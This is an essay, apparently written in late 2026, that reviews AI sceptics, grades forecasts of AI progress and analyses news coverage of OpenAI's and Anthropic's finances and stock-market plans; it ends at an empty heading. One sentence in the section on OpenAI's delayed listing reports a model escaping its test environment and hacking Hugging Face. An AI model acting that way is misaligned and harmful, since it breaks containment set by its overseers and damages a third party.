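The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is probably the best-known critic of the labs' technical claims. He argues that language models learn statistical patterns and fail unpredictably on problems unlike their training data, so making them larger won't make them reliable. He thinks AI also needs symbolic reasoning. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022 and announced diminishing returns again in November 2024. In July 2025 he argued that new models had vindicated him because they run computer code, which is symbolic, while working on an answer. The argument has some merit, but it makes his position hard to test. If every successful system with a tool attached counts as symbolic, the limit he predicted applies only to models without tools, which the labs have stopped relying on.

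In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, linguist Emily Bender and sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies, and they call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". They think talk of machine minds distracts people from what companies do to workers, artists and public services, and they regard predictions of doom as part of the sales pitch.

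O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes the supposed inevitability of superintelligence as a story tech leaders tell to put themselves in charge of everyone's safety. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that the metaphors on both sides misdirect public concern.

Higher test scores don't answer most of Bender and Hanna's complaints about how the technology is used, since a very capable system can still be bad for the people whose work it replaces. Their description of the technology has held up less well. They call a model a machine that extrudes text, but that doesn't settle whether the text is right, and models sometimes produce correct proofs.

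The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are often grouped with these critics but hold a different view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming a rival species. They restated their view with a third researcher in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will adapt more slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want to ask how trials could be faster, whereas optimists ignore the delay and defenders of the status quo treat it as settling the argument.

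Some researchers think the public is badly underprepared. Former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and forecaster Eli Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Sinha reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

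Kokotajlo and Kapoor disagree mainly about what happens if AI automates its own research. Kokotajlo thinks progress would become so fast that today's obstacles would soon stop mattering. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers on it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, concedes that the "normal technology" account holds only until some discontinuity such as self-improving AI.

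### The wall that wasn't there

At the end of 2024, people in AI were arguing about whether "scaling" had hit a wall, meaning that training larger models on more data no longer made them much better. On November 30, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, opened a survey to collect forecasts about AI in 2025 (*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 2025). While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark from 2% to 24%.

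Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the predictions of the survey's 421 forecasters with the results. The best FrontierMath score reached 40.7% by the end of 2025. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6%. People who took the claim that AI had hit a wall to mean it would stop improving were wrong within a year.

Some critics made a narrower claim, that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains, and they may have had a point. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed in February 2026 that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. They were very unsure, because the labs keep such details secret. If they were right, much of 2025's progress came from other methods, such as rewarding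 models for correct answers and giving them longer to work on a problem. The critics were wrong, though, to infer that the labs had nothing else to try.

When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, some of them decided that Narayanan and Kapoor had been right all along. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone persuaded of their thesis for this reason might not understand it. They were right to reject this support, because one weak product is little evidence of how fast society absorbs a technology.

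### Forecasts with numbers

The table compares some dated forecasts with what happened. SWE-bench Verified tests the ability to fix faults in real computer programs, and Cybench uses problems from professional hacking contests. A model's "time horizon" is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

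| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Result | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
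| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | FrontierMath in 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| LEAP public, 2025 | FrontierMath in 2030 | 50% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Superforecasters | Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
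| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Longest time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 | Forecasting Research Institute |

The AI Digest forecasters did best at predicting test scores. They weren't typical experts, since half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later, so predicting next year's test scores correctly evidently isn't much of a guide to who is right about AGI.

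Nearly everyone underestimated the three companies' revenue, which had grown almost fivefold in a year. Epoch AI considered whether the AI Digest respondents had misread the question or started from an outdated figure, and concluded that neither would explain the whole error.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of such forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Former Google head Eric Schmidt had predicted such progress in July 2025,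 and Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Benjamin Todd has a stake in this, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He does report his own misses, such as giving only a 7% chance to a mathematical result of this kind by the end of 2027. A bigger reservation is that the forecasters' mistakes were not independent. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Some forecasters guessed that it wouldn't, which may have been reasonable, but that one guess made them wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue.

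Expertise doesn't always improve forecasts much, either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and specialists make predictions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the two groups had done about equally well overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

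*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than almost any of these forecasts, and it was more accurate than most. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario's, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, and in February their different ways of averaging the results gave figures from 58% to 84%. The scenario was too fast by all of these measures, but a reader who had planned for it would have been less surprised by 2026 than one who had planned for progress to stall.

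### What the sceptics got right

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and it hasn't had one. This is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's view that abilities turn into economic change slowly, but it doesn't favor their view over that of people who expect superintelligence soon, who mostly made the same short-term prediction. The revenue figures fit the slow-adoption view less well, but they measure what customers pay, and a firm can spend heavily on AI before it benefits much.

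Enthusiasts also overestimated how much the public would worry. The median AI Digest forecaster thought that, by the end of 2025, about 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The actual figure was around 0.6%.

Many sceptical claims were true when people made them and then went out of date. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In the second quarter of that year, professional forecasters did beat a team of the ten best AI systems, by about 20 points per question, in a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from luck. De Neufville withdrew his claim that August in *Tetlock Among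 the Machines* (2026). He works with an AI forecasting company, but the contest results also support his new position.

A critic who says that AI can't do something today may be entirely right and still mislead readers who take it as a prediction.

### Company deadlines

Company leaders' most famous forecasts have a poor record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five prominent predictions by September 2026 and rated four as wrong. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, had said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. OpenAI's Sam Altman had forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The fifth prediction, that AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical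 Olympiad, came true in 2025 with Google DeepMind's system.

The one-in-five success rate doesn't represent company forecasts in general, because the site picks the loudest predictions, which tend to be the most extreme. Some of its grades are also debatable. Altman had written only that agents "may" join the workforce, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that by the end of 2025 programming agents did work more like employees. Pass-or-fail grading also treats a forecast that came true six months late the same as one that was never close. Todd's more useful rule of thumb is that when a company leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months.

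OpenAI says it met one recent deadline. In October 2025 Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026. That month OpenAI announced that it had one, which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports both statements. OpenAI set the target, wrote the definition and judged the result, so this is weaker evidence than a score on somebody else's test. It is also consistent with the failure of the agents that Kapoor and colleagues tested, since a good intern can finish an assigned task without being able to choose a research question and write a publishable paper. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March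 2028, which will be harder to meet just through the choice of definition.

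## How do journalists and online writers describe the labs' finances?

Most stories about the labs' finances repeat a few leaked figures and differ mainly in what they compare those figures with. In November 2026, OpenAI's valuation was 47% higher than in March but 11% lower than the one it had sought in September. Writers accurately presented that valuation as a triumph or a humiliation, depending on the comparison they chose.

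### What researchers have measured in AI news

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism report by Brennen and Nielsen, analyzed eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets and found that companies led British coverage of AI. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen gives these figures in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, and also cites a review of 30 studies from various countries, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

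Most of those studies predate ChatGPT, and they are better at showing who sets the agenda than whether the coverage is favorable. The 2018 method would probably classify a scathing article about OpenAI's quarterly results as coverage of a company announcement.

A more recent study, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), suggests that North American news is now fairly wary of AI. Piper and Pearman collected 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024, from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to identify the moral of each story and reduce it to keywords, then sorted the keywords into themes such as caution ("risk", "safety") and innovation ("progress", "growth"). Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than elsewhere. The gap shrank to 5 points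 after they adjusted for how negative the articles were.

They attribute most of the gap to North American news being gloomier in general. To test this, they compared the AI articles with 4,000 others that had come up in the same search but weren't mainly about AI. In North America, 33% of AI articles were likely to be rated negative, compared with 41% of the others, so the same newspapers seem to treat AI more gently than other subjects. Both figures were far higher than in the other regions.

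This test has a flaw, though. Piper and Pearman asked the models how the story represented *AI*, and the paper gives no separate wording for the comparison articles. If the models followed the instructions, the 41% describes passing mentions of AI, not the general mood of the news. Adjusting for negativity about AI would then also remove part of the caution that the researchers were trying to explain. In addition, the two models' lists of top keywords agreed only weakly to moderately. The regional difference looks solid, since it remained when Piper and Pearman left out each newspaper in turn, but the explanation for it is less certain.

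Neither study isolates coverage of the labs' finances. Piper and Pearman found that North American stories involving the finance industry were relatively positive about AI, but these include stories about banks using chatbots, and the sample ends before the events that made OpenAI's finances a daily subject. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) shows that business titles matter even outside financial news, since Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider supplied about a quarter of the American articles in its sample of AI risk coverage. Research on media coverage of AI is thin in general. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that only about eight (3.2%) analyzed news media.

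Nobody has counted how often journalists describe a lab's finances as proof of demand, a bubble, a race or a danger to the public. Writers have applied all four descriptions to OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public, so the plan can illustrate how each one works.

### Circular deals and the "backstop"

Journalists used the term "circular financing" for deals in which a supplier's money or shares help pay for its own products. In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill new data centers with Nvidia's chips. In October its rival AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI would earn the shares in stages by buying AMD's chips, provided AMD's share price reached certain targets.

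Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. In effect, it has swapped chips that cost $3 billion for a stake in the lab. That could be an excellent trade if the lab finds enough paying customers, but if it doesn't, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a large customer.

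Optimists took the deals as proof of demand, and AMD's shares rose by almost a quarter on the day it announced its deal. Sceptics were reminded of Lucent and Nortel, which lent telephone companies money to buy their equipment around 2000 and suffered badly when many of those customers failed. Supplier finance can be legitimate, as when carmakers lend to car buyers, but it makes a valuation harder to interpret. In March 2026 OpenAI closed a round with $122 billion in committed capital at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell computing power or chips to OpenAI, had promised $80 billion of it. They had reasons to invest that an ordinary shareholder doesn't have, so the valuation is weaker evidence of what outsiders thought the company was worth.

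Fears that the public would carry the risk intensified on November 5, 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government might provide a "backstop", or guarantee, to help finance AI infrastructure. A loan guarantee makes borrowing cheaper because the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't. Shareholders keep the profits if the project succeeds, while taxpayers cover the lenders' losses if it fails.

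Friar retracted the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had obscured her point. Altman added the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. But Altman also said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, and in October it had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to data centers. So OpenAI did want public help, but a tax credit would not make taxpayers responsible for the company's debts, as people feared a backstop would.

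Altman offered a different reassurance on a podcast around the same time, when the investor Brad Gerstner asked how OpenAI could afford its spending commitments. Altman said its revenue was higher than people thought and offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares. Fortune (2025) also reported that Altman would enjoy seeing people who predicted OpenAI's collapse bet against its stock and "get burned". Eager buyers show that other investors are optimistic, but not where the money for the data centers will come from, which was Gerstner's question.

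### The race to Wall Street

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft S-1 for a stock-market listing. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company said, adding that a listing "may be a while". Journalists mostly described a race to go public. Axios wrote in *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) that "the race is on" between OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) described three AI companies "racing to Wall Street debuts". The third was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which had absorbed the AI lab xAI in February and listed its shares in June.

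The race to go public was partly real, because OpenAI and Anthropic wanted money from many of the same investors. But calling it a race implies that a company that waits is losing, and OpenAI had given a reason to wait in its statement, saying that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Readers also learn little from coverage of the race about whether any of the companies is worth its price.

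Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) added up the valuations of SpaceX (about $1.8 trillion), Anthropic ($965 billion) and OpenAI ($852 billion). Only a small part of the $3.6 trillion would be for sale, and half of the total was SpaceX, whose business was mostly rocket launches and satellite internet. The Miami Herald (2026) expected the listings to be "the first real test" of whether the public would pay private investors' prices for AI. SpaceX's listing could only be a less clear test, since nobody can tell how much of its share price is for xAI.

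Other writers presented the SpaceX listing as a risk that Americans took on without choosing to. Many workers hold index funds in a 401(k), a retirement account offered through their employer. These funds buy every company in a stock index, including newly added ones, whatever the price. *IPO Delayed* (Duprey, 2026), an article for the stock-market site 24/7 Wall St., linked to an August story on the same site whose headline claimed that "forced buying" of SpaceX had already cost retirement accounts $500 million. Index funds do buy this way, but the loss would average only about $7 for each of the roughly 70 million Americans who actively participate in such plans.

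### Was the listing really late?

OpenAI gave up on listing in 2026, but its reported timetable late that year was almost the same as a year earlier. Fortune (2025) cited an October 2025 Reuters report that Friar was aiming for a 2027 listing, perhaps with a filing in late 2026. Altman said then that there was no date, and in December he said he was "0%" excited about running a public company. In 2026 the company considered listing sooner and filed its draft months earlier than Reuters had expected, but it paused in June. Dina (2026) reported that Friar told staff in August that OpenAI would list in 2027 or sooner. By December the target was the first half of 2027.

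Accounts differ more on the reasons for the pause than on the dates. In June, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a trillion-dollar valuation. In a September 12 Fortune interview that Duprey summarizes, Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" and said OpenAI had to focus on safety and working with governments. He added that the company must sometimes make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest. Duprey put these comments under a heading about "the Real Reason" for the delay.

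In a serious safety failure in late July, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to ThePrint. The incident can't have caused a pause that began in June, but it may have given Altman a better reason to continue it. OpenAI could also get money elsewhere. Four days after the interview, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* that private investors were offering to value the company at $1.2 trillion. Price and safety may both have mattered, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each did, so headline writers who pick one as the real reason are guessing.

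### The balance sheet and the employees' shares

OpenAI had no debt at the end of March 2026 and had spent just $46 million on buildings and equipment in the previous three months. Dina (2026) called this "suspiciously clean" in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, because the company also had about $665 billion in purchase commitments, mostly long-term deals to rent data centers and chips. A subheading in the article described the money as "hiding off the books".

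It's unfair to say OpenAI is "hiding" these commitments, because a promise to buy computing power in 2029 doesn't normally appear as a debt in 2026, just as a household's future electricity bills don't. Companies usually disclose large commitments in the notes to their accounts, and The Information, the subscription news site that broke the story, got its figures from OpenAI's financial statements. The size of the commitments is a better reason to worry. They come to about 19 times the $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI expects for 2026. If OpenAI couldn't pay, much of the loss would fall on suppliers such as Oracle that had built data centers for it, and on their lenders, a risk that OpenAI's own debt doesn't reveal.

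In August OpenAI let current and former employees sell about $7 billion in shares at a valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI bought the shares itself, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. The sale therefore used up cash and showed nothing about what outsiders would pay, although news of such a sale usually suggests demand. Calcalist's headline linked the sale to doubts about the IPO, which is reasonable in one respect, since staff who can already sell some shares have less reason to press for a listing. The sellers may have regretted selling, because the August price was about a third lower than the $1.25 trillion valuation at which investors bought in three months later.

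### One autumn, two stories

In September 2026, OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that the company cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion in October and the target to about $20 billion at the end of that month, after AI stocks fell and some investors reduced their commitments. It had received about $11 billion by November 6. OpenAI gave investors its third-quarter results on November 10.

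| Fact | Favorable comparison | Unfavorable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation of $1.25 trillion | 47% above March's $852 billion | 11% below the $1.4 trillion first sought |
| $11 billion received | Already over half of the revised target | Less than a tenth of the $122 billion committed in March |
| Third-quarter revenue of $10 billion | Almost 50% more than in the second quarter | Less than half of what OpenAI spent |
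| Adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion | $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 | Up from $10.1 billion |

On November 2, the technology site Futurism published *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026). Four days later, Deutscher (2026) reported the new funding in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. In October, unnamed sources had called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. OpenAI needed the money more than "opportunistic" suggests. The Information reports that OpenAI could use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, and at that rate $11 billion would last about three months.

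The quarterly results divided writers in the same way. Futurism's Landymore (2026) opened *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* by saying the company was "losing money out the wazoo". The Chinese finance site 金融界 put the jump in revenue before the growing loss in its headline, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), and explained in the article that revenue was growing faster than the loss. Both articles drew on the same Wall Street Journal report.

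Recent growth gives some support to the more hopeful reading. Revenue rose by almost 50% in a quarter, while costs, on the same adjusted basis, rose by about 24%. If both continued at those rates, OpenAI would break even in about a year. But OpenAI doesn't seem to expect this. It projects revenue of $105 billion for 2027, far less than such growth would bring, and The Information reports that it could still use up $40 billion in cash that year.

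News stories differ on the size of OpenAI's loss. Radar Digital, citing the Financial Times, gives about $13.5 billion, while the Wall Street Journal reports $10.9 billion. Adding the $2.6 billion that OpenAI paid its staff in shares to the Journal's figure gives the higher one. Companies often leave share-based pay out of "adjusted" results because no cash changes hands, but it leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

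OpenAI's critics had better reason to distrust its annualized revenue figures than its loss, which was already known. Landymore writes that in October the company put annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. The quarterly results fit the lower number much better. Annualized revenue of $70 billion would mean $5.8 billion in one month, well over half of OpenAI's revenue for the quarter. The earlier figure may have used a different definition, since there is no standard one. Even so, OpenAI gave investors who were negotiating a price in September a number 40% higher than the later one.

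The round was still open in December. OpenAI had planned to offer shares to rich individuals at the same valuation, but Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, relays a Financial Times report in which one financial adviser said that no wealthy client had shown any interest. HedgeCo.Net (2026), in *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*, described the plan as part of a pattern in which private companies turn to wealthy people as large institutions become choosier. A suspicious reader could call this passing the risk along, though few were willing to take it if the adviser's clients are typical. OpenAI replied to the Financial Times that its annualized revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter.

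### The "battle of narratives"

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, complained in early 2026 that critics were winning "the battle of narratives" about AI. He said that respected people had done "a lot of damage" by telling stories about the end of the world that scared others away from investing in AI and encouraged harmful regulation. *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, a New York Times article reprinted in Malaysia's The Star, reports his complaint and two responses to it.

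One answer is that Nvidia, then the world's most valuable company at $4.5 trillion, wasn't short of investors. A second is that much of the gloom comes from inside the industry. When asked on television whether the world would still need humans, Bill Gates replied, "Not for most things." The head of a safety team at Anthropic resigned with a warning that the world was "in peril". A third answer, from Nielsen's review of the research, is that industry mostly leads the coverage, which is generally positive.

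Huang was partly right. Piper and Pearman's results suggest that North American news contains more caution than news elsewhere, and William Quinn, a historian of financial bubbles, told the Times that he couldn't remember a boom "with such active hostility to it". His claim about investment is much weaker. OpenAI closed its $122 billion round within months of Huang's complaint. When investors pulled back in October, they had more immediate reasons, including falling AI stocks and doubts about whether spending on data centers would pay off. Huang also lumps together people who fear AI will be too powerful and people who think AI shares cost too much.

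### What commentators gain

Nearly everyone who writes or talks about OpenAI's finances has something to gain from describing them a particular way. Reporters depend on access because they learn about a private company's accounts mainly through leaks, and the people who leak have interests too. The Financial Times had six sources for its December story on the fundraising. A leaked valuation is often just a starting point for negotiation. An investor who wants a lower price benefits from a story about weak demand, and a company that wants a higher one benefits from a story about a $1.5 trillion valuation.

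The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* is a newsletter from a site that sells subscriptions to people who want such leaks early. The site has good reason to publish first and, because its readers invest money, to be accurate. Sites that rewrite other outlets' scoops for free depend more on clicks than on accuracy, and they lose nothing by choosing a dramatic verb. They also make the evidence look stronger than it is. A reader who saw ten headlines in early December about OpenAI's struggling round may have seen rewrites of a single Financial Times report.

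Duprey's article on the postponed listing carries a promotion for a free report on "the ten best stocks to buy right now" in exchange for the reader's email address. The site benefits when readers feel they must act on their investments, whether the news is good or bad. Investors who comment in public usually own shares or are betting against them. On a podcast in September, the investor Jordi Visser counted Bitcoin, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as "$8 trillion of things that none of them make money". His total put OpenAI at around $2 trillion, although investors that month were offering to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion.

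Some people who comment on the labs' finances also have policy aims. OpenAI wanted tax credits for data centers, and Huang, who sells the chips that go into them, wanted lighter regulation. Some critics want strict rules for AI, and evidence of reckless finances helps their case. These motives don't make their claims false, and several of the harshest stories about OpenAI got the numbers right. The New York Times disclosed one conflict of interest in its article on Huang's complaint, telling readers that it was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement.

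## What did Anthropic's stock-market listing reveal?

Anthropic's listing confirmed that the company's earnings roughly matched the leaked figures. It also revealed about $900 billion in spending commitments, several times what Anthropic could pay from its cash. The company's value remained unclear. On the first day of trading, November 19, 2026, journalists valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion in the morning and $1.3 trillion after the close, although the share price fell only 13% in between.

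### What people believed before the filing

For most of 2026, outsiders knew Anthropic's finances only from leaks and the figures it chose to publish. The best known figure was its "run-rate revenue", or annualized revenue, which was $47 billion in May. According to an account relayed in *Quoting Karen Kwok for Reuters Breakingviews* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic's calculation starts with the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage. Annualizing those sales means multiplying them by about 13, so one unusually busy month can make the whole year look better.

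The blog Live in the Future objected that Anthropic counts its revenue "gross". If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company that keeps $30, Anthropic counts the full $100, whereas OpenAI counts only what is left after Microsoft takes its share. The blog estimated that Anthropic's first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion would be about $3.4 billion on OpenAI's basis, compared with OpenAI's $5.7 billion. That estimate is probably too low because it deducts an assumed 30% from all of Anthropic's sales, including those it makes directly. But the blog was right that headlines comparing the two companies used revenue figures calculated in different ways.

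In August, Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported, based on leaked documents, that Anthropic was telling prospective investors its second-quarter revenue had grown at least 14-fold in a year, to $11.5 billion. Buyers were already eager in July, when Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* that private trades implied a valuation of $1.2 trillion, though almost nobody was willing to sell.

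Anthropic also told investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called this absurd because the whole US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic sells worldwide and a potential market is what all sellers could earn if every potential customer bought. But a total for all sellers is nearly useless for pricing Anthropic's shares, because it doesn't show how much of the market Anthropic will win. Fortune's article included a warning that professionals would read the number as a mission statement while ordinary investors might take it literally.

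Optimism had faded by October. Scherer (2026) wrote in *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street* that leaked third-quarter figures showed growth had "slowed to a crawl".

### What the prospectus showed

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26. The prospectus reported revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The leaked quarterly revenue figures, $4.8 billion and $11.5 billion, add up to the same total. They also support the run-rate figure from May, because four quarters like the second would bring in $46 billion.

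The objection about gross revenue still applies even though the official figures match the leaked ones. If the leaked figures were gross, the official ones are too. This matters when comparing the share price with revenue, but not when looking at profit, because profit is calculated after subtracting the cloud companies' share of revenue as a cost.

The enormous loss is mostly an accounting effect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a long commentary on the document, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains that the loss came from revaluing notes that investors could exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $10 on such a note and the shares promised in exchange rise in value to $40. The company must record a $30 loss, although no money has left its bank account. Existing owners do bear a cost, because the noteholders get part of the company cheaply, but the loss isn't a sign that the business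 loses money on its customers.

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year. It had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand. In the third quarter it had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, meaning it kept 11 cents of each dollar of revenue before taxes and the costs that "adjusted" figures leave out. At least on this measure, Anthropic made money on its operations, contrary to the belief that leading labs can only lose it.

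The claim that growth had slowed to a crawl is harder to judge. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Growth of 47% in three months would still be extraordinary for almost any other company, but quarterly totals can hide a stall. If monthly sales had been $2.8 billion, $3.8 billion and $4.9 billion in the second quarter and then $5.6 billion in every month of the third, the quarterly total would have risen by 46% even though sales had stopped growing after July. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had been through a difficult period, in which customers disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's new one. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

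The spending commitments were the most important news. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, puts them at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing and the infrastructure behind it. Scherer calls this "off-balance-sheet debt" worth more than 25 times Anthropic's yearly revenue. As with OpenAI's smaller commitments, "debt" is the wrong word. The ratio is also based on past yearly revenue. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue would be $67 billion a year, and the commitments would be about 13 times that.

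Even with the money from the listing, Anthropic would have roughly $249 billion, a little over a quarter of what it has promised to spend. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or more share sales. If Anthropic grew only at a normal company's pace, it might be unable to pay for computers it had ordered in the expectation of faster growth.

Anthropic listed ordinary risks, such as lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of key staff, as well as some specific to AI labs. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this.

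The listing also showed that buyers would have little say in how the company is run. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects most of the board. A single share held by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Shareholders can't replace the company's leaders if they think it is spending too much on computers or safety, though they can sell their shares.

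### From $70 to nearly $120

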